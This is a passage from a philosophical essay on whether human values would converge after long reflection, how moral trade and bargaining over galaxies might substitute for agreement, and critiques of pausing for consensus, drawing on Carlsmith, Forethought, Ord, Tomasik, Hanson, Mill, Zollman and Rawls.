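People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions over simple general principles, what to do when their preferences conflict, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after some idealising procedure. It is difficult to say which procedure that should be.

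Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is made of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and it cannot explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith could create that world or a world of happy puppies. If whatever the enlarged self values is by definition valuable for him, choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. But he can reasonably wonder whether the enlargement made him wiser or turned him into an alien. The same doubt arises in more ordinary cases. A novel might contain no falsehoods or errors of logic and still regularly turn altruists into egoists. Altruists whom it would convert must decide whether their ideal reflection includes reading it.

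Carlsmith finds no neutral way to settle such questions. People with all the facts would still have to resolve conflicts among their values, and the order in which they learned those facts might affect the outcome. They could use whatever procedure they prefer now, but many people have no settled preference, and those who do may be mistaken. Asking which procedure they would prefer after idealising is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. He allows that many procedures might happen to reach the same conclusions. If they don't, a person can consult imagined wiser selves for advice, but still has to choose which of them to follow.

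Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, reaches a similar conclusion by working through how reflection would go in practice. He imagines someone with unlimited time, a mansion by a lake, a superintelligent adviser and the ability to run experiments on copies of themselves. If they reflect alone, loneliness may distort their thinking. If they invite people they love, those people's values will influence them. They might reach different convictions by reading the same philosophers in a different order. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when no unique set of values fits everything there is to know about that person.

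Gloor contrasts open-minded reflection, in which people delay forming convictions while they learn, with conservative reflection, in which they protect some convictions from the start. He advises nearly everyone against either extreme. But he thinks it can be reasonable to form some convictions early, because people need judgement even to set up their reflection, and they may be better judges of a familiar moral question than of how to design experiments in virtual reality. He compares morality to athletic fitness. A runner can train for marathons while knowing that a sprinter is fit in a different and equally defensible way.

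If many people reflect like this, some disagreement will survive because they chose to keep it. They risk protecting mistaken convictions, which can feel just as secure as correct ones. A slaveholder in 1800 could also have protected his convictions from the start, and Gloor accepts that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice the moral catastrophes around them.

One can also keep the idea of idealised values without expecting everyone's to match. Sobel defends an account on which a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after deliberating properly. Two people may deliberate equally well and want different things, though Sobel does not try to prove that people would diverge. Claims about reasons can still be true or false. If two friends argue about whether a third has reason to change careers, they are arguing about what she would want if she thought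 it through, which is as much a matter of fact as what red wine does to the body. The two friends could agree on what reasons each person has and still want different things done with a galaxy.

### Humans and AI systems

Some people who fear that AI systems will have the wrong values trust humans to do better, because they think humans share enough to agree after reflection. Carlsmith questions that assumption. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI's values could go almost anywhere once it began to reflect. A mind with false beliefs can correct them when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects goals that are consistent and harmful. Soares adds that early AI minds will be messy, so their final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy too, and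 that failed predictions don't correct their goals either. Humans start closer to one another than to AI systems, but nobody has shown how close they must start to end up agreeing.

People who are alike in most ways can already want opposite things. Negative utilitarians, who care only or mainly about reducing suffering, often think like classical utilitarians and read the same blogs. But taken to the extreme, the classical view favors a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians may prefer an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people had the best possible experiences inside a simulated world, which Yudkowsky has used as an example of a future that has lost nearly all its value. Reflection might reconcile these views, but Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

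Carlsmith does not conclude that everyone should distrust everyone else. Taken far enough, the same reasoning would lead people to distrust their own future selves, since a book or a love affair might change their values slightly. He takes this as a reason to question the argument's assumptions. He also thinks many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of what an AI with a worthless goal might produce.

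Forethought doubts the common expectation that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. It thinks it more likely that either almost nobody would converge with those who started from different preferences, or humans, aliens and AI systems would largely converge. If only a tiny range of futures is any good, similar preferences are not enough to lead people to it, just as two people with similar tastes would be unlikely to pick the same needle out of a haystack. They would also need something beyond human nature, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and other intelligent beings should find those arguments convincing too.

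Despite its scepticism, Forethought recommends acting mostly as if broad convergence were possible. If nobody converges, a person with a billionth of the world's power could multiply that power by a hundred and still add less than a millionth of the value they would get by controlling everything. If convergence is broad, the future is likely to be worth far more to begin with, and a career spent making it safer or better could plausibly add more value than that.

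### Why disagreement might be smaller or cost less

Disagreement does less harm on satiable views, where a limited amount of resources achieves nearly all the possible value. If one person wants a flourishing society with plenty of music and another wants the same society with a little more sport, both might consider either version nearly ideal. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, so every galaxy put to the wrong use is a further loss. Yudkowsky has argued that one small change to human values could ruin the future, but Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples, such as removing consciousness, are rather special kinds of small change. Many other differences may be harmless. However, Forethought expects linear views to become more common as people grow richer and reflect more.

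Shared biology may also settle many of the open questions. Humans have similar bodies and brains, and most of them dislike pain, tire of repetition and love particular people. These similarities probably keep human values within a much narrower range than the values of all possible minds. But they do not obviously lead everyone to the same values, as the two kinds of utilitarian show. People may also learn to change their biology. Someone who had removed boredom from her mind, for example, would lose one of the main reasons others have for wanting a varied future.

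Convergence theorists can also reply, as Parfit did, that ethics is young. Philosophers who disagree after a few generations might agree after a million years. Sceptics can accept that present disagreement is weak evidence of lasting disagreement, because their case rests on the lack of any known process that would lead people with different starting points to agree. If moral truths exist and people can detect them, there is such a process, and sceptics are left with their claim that people would not act on what they learned.

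### Agreement about the worst futures

People who cannot agree on the best future may still agree on many of the worst. Carlsmith thinks that none of the values he could plausibly reach through reflection would favour torturing cats or spending everything on eating bricks, even if they differed in other ways. Similarly, a group can reject a voting system that would make everyone lose horribly before agreeing on which system to use.

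The calculation with ten questions suggests one reason for this. Two people may need to agree on all ten to want the same ideal future, but to rule out a future full of agony, they may need to agree only that agony is bad. A 90% chance of agreeing on that one question would not be reduced by the other nine, and the real chance is probably higher.

People who agree that agony is bad may still disagree about which beings can feel it, as they do over chickens and may do over digital minds. They may also disagree about how much happiness would make up for it. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. A future with five units of happiness for every unit of suffering would be slightly better than nothing if suffering had a weight of four (5 − 4 = 1), but much worse than nothing if it had a weight of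 ten (5 − 10 = −5). Two people whose weights fell within MacAskill's range could disagree about whether that future was worth having.

Extinction divides people more sharply than large-scale suffering does, because some people with suffering-focused views would not count it among the worst futures. Agreement is likely to be widest about intense, pointless suffering in beings that everyone recognises as able to suffer. Even then, people must care enough to give up other things to prevent it, which they will do most readily when they have to give up little.

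## The view that compromise can take the place of agreement

People who still disagree after long reflection might not need to agree before they act. They could instead divide the available resources or exchange concessions.

Ord made compromise a fallback within the long reflection. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, quotes the passage in *The Precipice* where he allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes. He says humanity should then look for the future that offers "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives", and an endnote discusses deals in which people with different worldviews divide up the galaxies. MacAskill suggested a similar compromise, between ordinary flourishing and pure bliss, in one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected.

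### Trading across moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. In this moral trade, each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about more, and each thinks the world is better for it.

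People can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still make sense if they disagree about some of the facts, such as which campaign is more effective. If each believes that their own campaign gets twice as much done per dollar as the other side's, each sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own campaign. Each should then still accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that campaign.

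Such trades are rare, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. She also can't know whether he would have given up meat anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. A deposit that people lose if they cheat would help with broken promises, but no contract can establish what someone would have done without it. Offering payment could also encourage bad behaviour, since a person who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

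A few institutions have tried to make moral trade easier. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. This gave Gore a vote where it might affect the result, without lowering Nader's share of the national vote, which had to reach 5% for him to receive federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send both to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved questions of election law.

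Forethought expects advanced AI to remove some of these obstacles. AI systems could make contracts that nobody can break and spend vast amounts of time looking for deals on people's behalf. These abilities would prevent broken promises, but would help less against people who misrepresent what they would otherwise have done.

### When two views fit together

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applied similar reasoning to a contest for control of the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering in those ecosystems, even if that means removing most of them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from a fight. But the two sides care most about different animals, so they could instead agree to let the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering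 animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If both sides value this outcome at 60, both do better than they would by fighting.

The bargain over the Milky Way is a much more extreme case of this. Suppose that a billion galaxies are within reach and that, without a bargain, the people who want ordinary lives would fight the total utilitarians for all of them, with each side equally likely to win. Each group would then expect to get half of what it wants. Under the bargain, the people who want ordinary lives get the Milky Way, which is almost everything they want because their view is satiable. The utilitarians, whose view is linear, give up only one galaxy in a billion, so both groups get nearly 100% of what they want.

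They would have less to gain if the alternative were a peaceful split. With half a billion galaxies, the people who want ordinary lives would already have nearly everything they wanted, so the utilitarians would need to offer something else in exchange for the surplus. Forethought lists several differences that could still make a trade worthwhile. Some people may care especially about the solar system, certain kinds of planets, or receiving goods soon, while others are indifferent.

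Two groups with linear views are harder to reconcile. If they have equal power and take half the galaxies each, each gets 50% of what it wants, which is no better than an even chance of winning everything. They can do better only with a hybrid good, meaning a single use of resources that both value highly. If one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group considers such beings 80% as good as its own ideal, filling every galaxy with them would give both groups 80% instead of 50%. A hybrid worth less than 50% to each would be worse than splitting the galaxies.

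A hybrid good could at most double what two equal groups get. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, and that such a good is unlikely to exist. Even a hybrid that gives each of two groups 80% of the value of its ideal may be rare. If each group's ideal is a particular kind of mind, anything in between may be nearly worthless to both.

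People with similar views may gain least from trading with each other. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care above all about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes, so either could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia.

How much this matters depends on how much Annie values Bob's worship. If she considers it 95% as good as her own, an equal split already gives her 97.5% of what she wants, and she has little reason to trade. If she considers it worthless, she gets 50% and has no good way to improve on that. So the fact that two moral views are similar is reassuring only if the people who hold them also value the worlds the others want to create.

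### Who gets how much

Usually many deals would leave both sides better off, and the two sides must choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains over the no-deal outcome and choosing the deal with the largest product. In the example with the 80% hybrid, filling every galaxy with the hybrid gives each group a gain of 30, for a product of 900. If one group kept a tenth of the galaxies for its own ideal, the gains would be 32 and 22, for a product of only 704.

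The table shows how the galaxies are divided under Nash's rule when the groups have unequal power and group A would hold more of the galaxies without a deal. Any galaxies that don't go to the hybrid go to A's own ideal.

| Galaxies held without a deal (A / B) | Share that goes to the hybrid | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% / 20% | 62.5% | 87.5 | 50 |
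| 90% / 10% | 31.25% | 93.75 | 25 |
| 99% / 1% | 3.125% | 99.4 | 2.5 |

Whenever power is unequal in this table, B ends up with two and a half times what it would have had without the bargain. When one of A's galaxies is converted to the hybrid, A loses a fifth of a galaxy's value and B gains four fifths. By giving A one galaxy, B could therefore get at most five others converted, which are worth four galaxies to B. B would refuse anything worth less than one, and Nash's rule gives the midpoint between one and four, which is two and a half. A group that starts with very little therefore still has very little after the bargain.

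The blog post *Gains from trade* objects to Nash's rule, arguing that multiplying two people's utilities makes no intrinsic sense. A rival rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. It produces the same figures as Nash's rule in every row of the table, so the choice between the two would matter less here than the balance of power.

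The no-deal outcome can favour one side even if both are equally strong. Suppose two groups with linear views and no hybrid good are equally likely to win a war for the galaxies. War would ruin a fifth of what the first group hopes to build and three fifths of what the second hopes to build, so the expected value of fighting is equivalent to 40% of the galaxies in peacetime for the first group and 20% for the second. A peaceful division leaves another 40% to share, and Nash's rule splits that equally. The first group gets 60% of the galaxies and the second 40%, only because war would ruin more of what the second hopes to build. A group could exploit this by deliberately making the other's no-deal outcome worse, which can turn bargaining into extortion.

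Tomasik accepts that the terms of a compromise depend on each side's power and thinks this is unavoidable, though he knows it conflicts with the idea that everyone deserves an equal say. He also advises small but growing movements not to compromise too early, much as the founders of a promising company may refuse to sell.

Some groups might prefer to fight. Robin Hanson wrote that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Econlib (2009) replied that some sides may be better at conflict and that one willing side is enough to start it. Skill at fighting does not rule out a deal, because the stronger side can demand a larger share. Compromise is harder with a group that prefers to gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. To this person, half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as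 much as all of it, so they would rather toss a coin for all of it than take half. They would prefer a guaranteed share only if it were more than about 71% of the matter. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

### A parliament or a division of property

Society could reach these bargains in several ways. Nick Bostrom and Ord originally proposed the moral parliament for an individual who is unsure which moral view is right. The person imagines a parliament where each view has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. A whole society could instead give each view seats in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The main alternative, which MacAskill suggested in 2018, is to give everyone an equal share of the universe and then let them trade.

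If 40% of people hold a view and have 40% of the seats, a united bloc with the other seats can do as it likes under simple majority rule and has no need to bargain. Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if each proposal would pass with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The minority would then seem to have a 40% chance of getting its way, so the majority would have a reason to offer concessions. An equal division would instead give the minority 40% of the galaxies. People with a linear view would value that about as much as a 40% chance of getting everything, but people with a satiable view would much prefer the galaxies because they would guarantee them nearly all they want.

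Property is less suited to questions that concern everyone. Someone who thinks that nobody anywhere should create suffering minds would have to buy the cooperation of every owner who wanted to create them, whereas a parliament could ban it with one law. But a parliament could also ban something harmless that the minority treasures, and property protects people from that.

Compromise may also be easier if it comes early. According to Forethought, many people today could get most of what they want from a limited supply of personal goods, and others could win their agreement by giving up little. Once those people are very rich, any further wants they have may be linear, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, and satisfying them would take far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space, over claims to galaxies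 that nobody has reached. Tomasik also thinks this would be the easiest time, because a message across the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, and its reply would take some 220 million years, and one party could hardly check whether another had kept its word. He suggests that the factions could agree beforehand on what every probe will carry, or settle each galaxy together so that they can monitor one another.

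### How small a minority could still do well

A collector who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because other people care less about those coins than he does. Forethought hopes that a small group with the right moral view could do the same with galaxies. It considers groups as small as one person in a million, which MacAskill notes is about 8,000 people today.

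If everyone received an equal share, 8,000 people with a satiable view would have far more than they needed. They could also trade part of their share for concessions that others would mind little. For example, if most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds and improving it took few resources, a small number of people who cared could secure large improvements through such trades.

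With a linear view, the same group would start with a millionth of what it wanted. It could buy galaxies from people who had no use for them, but so could everyone else with a linear view, including people who want more monuments to themselves. Forethought's rough guess is that a group's share among people with linear preferences would be about ten times its share of the whole population. If so, and if people with satiable views sold everything they didn't need, the group's share of the galaxies would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. It would still miss out on 99.999% of what it hoped for, unless other buyers' plans happened to suit it.

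Forethought concludes that if nobody carries out threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future on satiable views but fall short on linear ones. It recommends giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this could achieve nearly all the value possible on those views while others lose very little. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of the value it could. He now estimates between 5% and 10% because of arguments about convergence and trade, though he says in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that this estimate leaves aside s-risks.

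### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear views could gain far more from trade if they had some values in common. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, but that none of them values enough to pay for alone. *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a stand-in for whatever everyone values, perhaps happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. Acting separately, they would all choose simulations. If they all switched to consensium, each would give up one galaxy worth 1,000 to them and get a million galaxies worth 1 each, a thousandfold gain.

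However, each person does even better by cheating. If everyone else switches, someone who keeps their simulations gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, slightly more than the million they would get by cooperating. Everyone faces the same temptation, so the arrangement may collapse.

Forethought first hoped that voluntary contracts could stop people from free-riding on shared goods, but became sceptical. In an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal voids the contract. If 90% is enough, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. More speculatively, people might fund shared goods without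 a government because they see their choice as evidence that similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will do the same. This would remove the temptation to free-ride, but only for people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice.

The argument for spreading power depends on what people want. If each person wants only a fixed amount for themselves, a single ruler may leave more for shared goods than billions of people who each satisfy their own wants first. Many people today also seem to give away a fixed share of their income regardless of how much good each dollar does, and coordination would not change how much they give. In the comments on an earlier post, *Moral public goods*, one reader doubted that donors value a world without poverty, since they make so little effort to coordinate, and suspected that donors mainly want to see themselves as good people.

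People may also cooperate on something bad. Forethought mentions that they might jointly punish wrongdoers excessively, or keep vast regions of space as nature reserves with nothing of value in them. Anyone who thought such a project harmful would prefer that everyone spend their galaxies on themselves.

### Who and what a bargain leaves out

Trade can serve only the values of people who have something to trade. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, or could shift wealth from workers to the owners of capital, and that fewer value systems would then shape the future. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds a certain view and rulers are a random sample of the population. The chance that at least one ruler holds the view is about 1% with ten rulers and over 99.99% with 10,000. Real rulers are not a random sample, and some views may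 be especially rare among people who seek power.

A majority can also forbid what a minority most wants. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which arguably ban some of the best goods available from a hedonist's point of view. A future majority might likewise ban blissful minds, even in galaxies that none of its members will ever visit. If its members are merely uneasy about such minds, the minority may be able to pay them to lift the ban. But if they believe such minds are a moral disaster wherever they exist, no division of the galaxies will satisfy both groups.

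Some people refuse to put a price on what they value. Tomasik cites research suggesting that offers of money make people less willing to compromise on something sacred to them, such as holy land, though they are more open to exchanging it for something else sacred. Others may accept that a trade would improve the world and still think it wrong. MacAskill gives the example of someone who believes that carbon offsets do good but objects on principle to buying them. Such people could agree to divide territory and leave each other alone, but they would miss many of the gains from trade.

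Animals, future people and perhaps digital minds cannot bargain. Paul's agreement with Victoria helps farmed animals only because she cares about them. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make the world worse in the view of people outside it, though he expects most trades to benefit outsiders if people of all views take part. Beings without resources have less reason to expect that benefit. Two groups that both ignored the suffering of digital minds could make a trade that created billions of miserable ones, and both groups would believe that the world had improved.

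## The view that consensus should not be sought

People who hope for convergence and people who prefer to bargain both want humanity to avoid irreversible acts until it reaches some kind of agreement. Some critics think holding everyone back for so long would do more harm than deciding early. Others think humanity should not try to end disagreement about values, because it is useful or because people can at least live with it permanently.

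### Holding everyone back

*Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that practically irreversible changes happen all the time. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the result is too hard to reverse. Nobody decided that English should become the main language of science and aviation, for example, but replacing it now would mean retraining millions of people. Preventing all gradual change of this kind for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, which is a single exceptional event. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

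Over centuries under such a government, people would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required near-unanimity, a minority of one in 100 could keep it going, and the pause might itself become a form of lock-in. A fixed end date would remove that veto, but then anyone who disliked the way the debate was going could wait for the deadline.

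In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks why people would keep to the arrangement. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and many people in each would have to give up gains of their own for the sake of very distant descendants. If the first group to reach the stars could gain a great deal, a group might benefit from breaking the agreement. Groups that expected others to break it would have even more reason to go first, much as the Allies built nuclear weapons partly to keep the Axis powers from getting them first. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could make everyone comply.

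Even a small risk of defection matters over such long periods. If there were a 1% chance in each century that somebody would break the agreement, it would have a 97% chance of lasting 300 years, a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million years. These figures are illustrative, but the objection is much weaker against a pause of a few centuries, which Ord would accept, than against MacAskill's longer periods.

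AI might make the wait much shorter. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10^36 operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. Such a machine would need only a millionth of a second to do as much thinking as humanity has ever done. But people would first have to build it, and they might make a disastrous, irreversible choice before then.

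### Choices that come before the reflection

Stocker doubts that humanity could follow Ord's proposal to make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people would want to reflect carefully before creating either. MacAskill's debaters might also have enhanced their own intelligence before they could discuss whether humans should do so.

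The debaters might also defend whatever had made their society possible, as Aristotle defended slavery. If humanity had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, the debaters might be reluctant to conclude that those systems had mattered morally.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) find a similar circularity in the definition of existential risk. If an existential risk is a threat to humanity's potential, people need some idea of that potential before they can tell whether they are safe. Someone who hopes that humans will overcome their biological limits may see slower technological progress as a risk, while others may see faster progress as one. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter and that most people would probably agree to avoid extinction, but they expect much more disagreement beyond that.

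These objections show that no reflection could start with every option open, but some options would still be worth protecting. A treaty limiting nuclear arsenals constrains later generations far less than a permanent world state would, and people who want to keep their options open can choose the steps towards safety that are easiest to undo.

### A narrower pause

Defenders of the long reflection also don't have to support central control. Hanson's own post quotes Ord's warning that a world with a single point of control could lock in bad values. Ord would prefer the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

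In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a decentralised version in which many different cultures would exist side by side. Fairly free migration would provide some evidence about which societies people prefer to live in, and international rules would prevent any one culture from conquering the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes his description at length.

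A ban on a few irreversible acts would also allow most other changes. Under a treaty against sending settlers to other stars, people could still change their laws, their religions and most of their technology. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A narrow ban would therefore avoid much of the objection about world government, though someone would still have to stop unauthorised launches. It would do nothing about the gradual changes Hanson describes, and these could affect which values people find convincing centuries later.

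The essay on stagnation argues that a long pause would make people worse at reasoning. People who misunderstand the world do worse in war and commerce. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because they help a group demand resources. If the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and moral argument might turn into propaganda. The essay adds that MacAskill's safeguards could work against each other. He suggests possible limits on population to keep any country from becoming too powerful, but these might force the most attractive countries to turn migrants away. Migration would then reveal much less about where people wanted to live. The essay concludes that humanity should reflect while it grows and settles space.

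This argument assumes severe limits on growth, which the essay acknowledges the long reflection may not require. Competition is also a poor test of values. MacAskill points out that a society is not morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. If people settled space while the debate continued, most galaxies might go to whoever left first and expanded fastest. Letting competition decide therefore means choosing the values that help a group expand.

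### Dissent as a check on error

Someone could accept a narrow pause and still not want it to end in agreement. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a society needs dissenters even when most of its members are right. A suppressed opinion may be true, and those who suppress it assume that they cannot be mistaken. More often, each side has part of the truth. Even if the accepted view is entirely correct, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it and hold it as a "dead dogma".

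Mill argued that a belief gains support from going unrefuted only if everyone has been free to challenge it. He also argued that people should test different ways of life in practice. Both arguments are especially strong before an irreversible decision, because dissenters who are proved right afterwards can no longer change the outcome.

Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and thought this both inevitable and necessary. He regretted only that people would lose the understanding that comes from defending a belief against real opponents, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute. He noted that even the Catholic Church listened to a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. A society nearly unanimous about how to settle space could likewise pay capable people to argue against the plan.

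### Groups that agree too quickly

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied a related danger with mathematical models. His paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two of them, C and D, try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get discouraging results. Such results have a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

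The table shows how likely each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At the start | After seeing only their own results | After seeing both sets of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% (no test) | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% (no test) | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If C and D share their results, all four researchers fall below 50% and use the old treatment. They then learn nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both trials go wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's results, she would have stayed above 50% and run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

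Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups, each researcher saw only the results of their two neighbours in a ring. In others, everyone saw everyone's results. Each researcher began with a random belief, and the new method was always better. A run ended when everyone had abandoned the new method or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that it was better. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the rings reached the right answer more often, but the fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded.

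This advantage is fragile. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, note that Zollman gave the two methods almost identical success rates, 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it almost disappeared at 53%. They found that limited communication helps only with hard problems, those with few researchers, little data and options that are nearly equally good, so they advise against reducing communication. But they accept a broader result from Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, that groups do better if their members disagree for a while. Disagreement can also last too long in that model, where researchers who both start with extreme beliefs and see few of one another's results never settle on the truth.

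In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) give the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most blamed acid until work in the 1980s showed that bacteria were the main cause. Historians have questioned how much the 1954 study mattered. Wu and O'Connor also review ways to maintain disagreement, including stubbornness and distrust between groups. They consider many of these impractical or unethical, and think it more promising for funders to spread research across different topics.

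In ethics too, an option probably stops producing evidence when everyone abandons it. If every society gave up religious life, for example, people would learn little more about what is good or bad in it. Limited communication may also be useful for moral questions, since clear evidence about them is scarce. A single debate among 10 billion people resembles the fully connected group, so it might be safer for separate communities to reflect partly on their own.

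However, the models rely on feedback that ethics may lack. Researchers can see whether a patient recovers, and they agree on what recovery means. Two people who observe the same blissful mind may disagree about whether the experiment succeeded, and if moral realism is false, there may be no correct answer. The models also support delaying agreement rather than avoiding it forever, since all the successful groups in them eventually agree.

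### Why free people go on disagreeing

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that lasting disagreement is the normal result of freedom. The evidence on hard moral questions is complicated, important concepts are vague, and people give different weight to the same considerations. Their judgement also depends on their life experience, which differs from person to person. Rawls called these difficulties the burdens of judgement, and they affect even honest and well-informed people. He thought that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society committed to one religious or moral outlook. If he was right, near-unanimity about what is ultimately valuable would be a reason to suspect oppression.

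Rawls still thought that people could share political principles for different reasons. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, a Kantian because people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because it makes people happier. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, who tolerated each other only while neither side could win. People who support toleration on principle have reason to continue even when their side becomes stronger, so their agreement is more secure than a truce.

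Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy. People with a million years to think might resolve some conflicts of evidence, but they would still have different experiences. The kind of agreement Rawls described could settle who may decide how to use a galaxy and which rights they must respect, but people would still have to agree on which minds have those rights.

### Living together without convergence

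In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further than Rawls. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would come to agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry, and argue that theories of AI safety can likewise do without convergence. They mainly criticize Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which they say treats people's imagined, corrected wishes as more authoritative than their actual ones.

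Opponents of seeking consensus argue that many disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. Some communities trust experiments as evidence, while others trust scripture or their elders. People also follow customs without knowing why they work, so they cannot easily tell which rules are essential. In their view, practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep the peace. Someone may obey a court ruling they think is wrong because they respect the process, fear punishment or have always obeyed.

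Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They want AI systems to keep learning from approval and disapproval and to take account of context. A comedy-writing assistant, for example, could make jokes that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. They would let communities adapt the systems they use, and would spread authority over those systems among users, companies and regulators. They also want institutions that stop any person, AI system or coalition from gaining overwhelming power.

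They apply the same reasoning to extinction. Nearly everyone can support the slogan of preventing it, but any real plan must specify what sacrifices are needed and who should make them, and many cultures put sacred values above survival. They deny that their approach is relativism, because people can rigorously study which methods of managing conflict work. They still condemn war crimes, but as a practical rule that protects coexistence rather than as a timeless truth.

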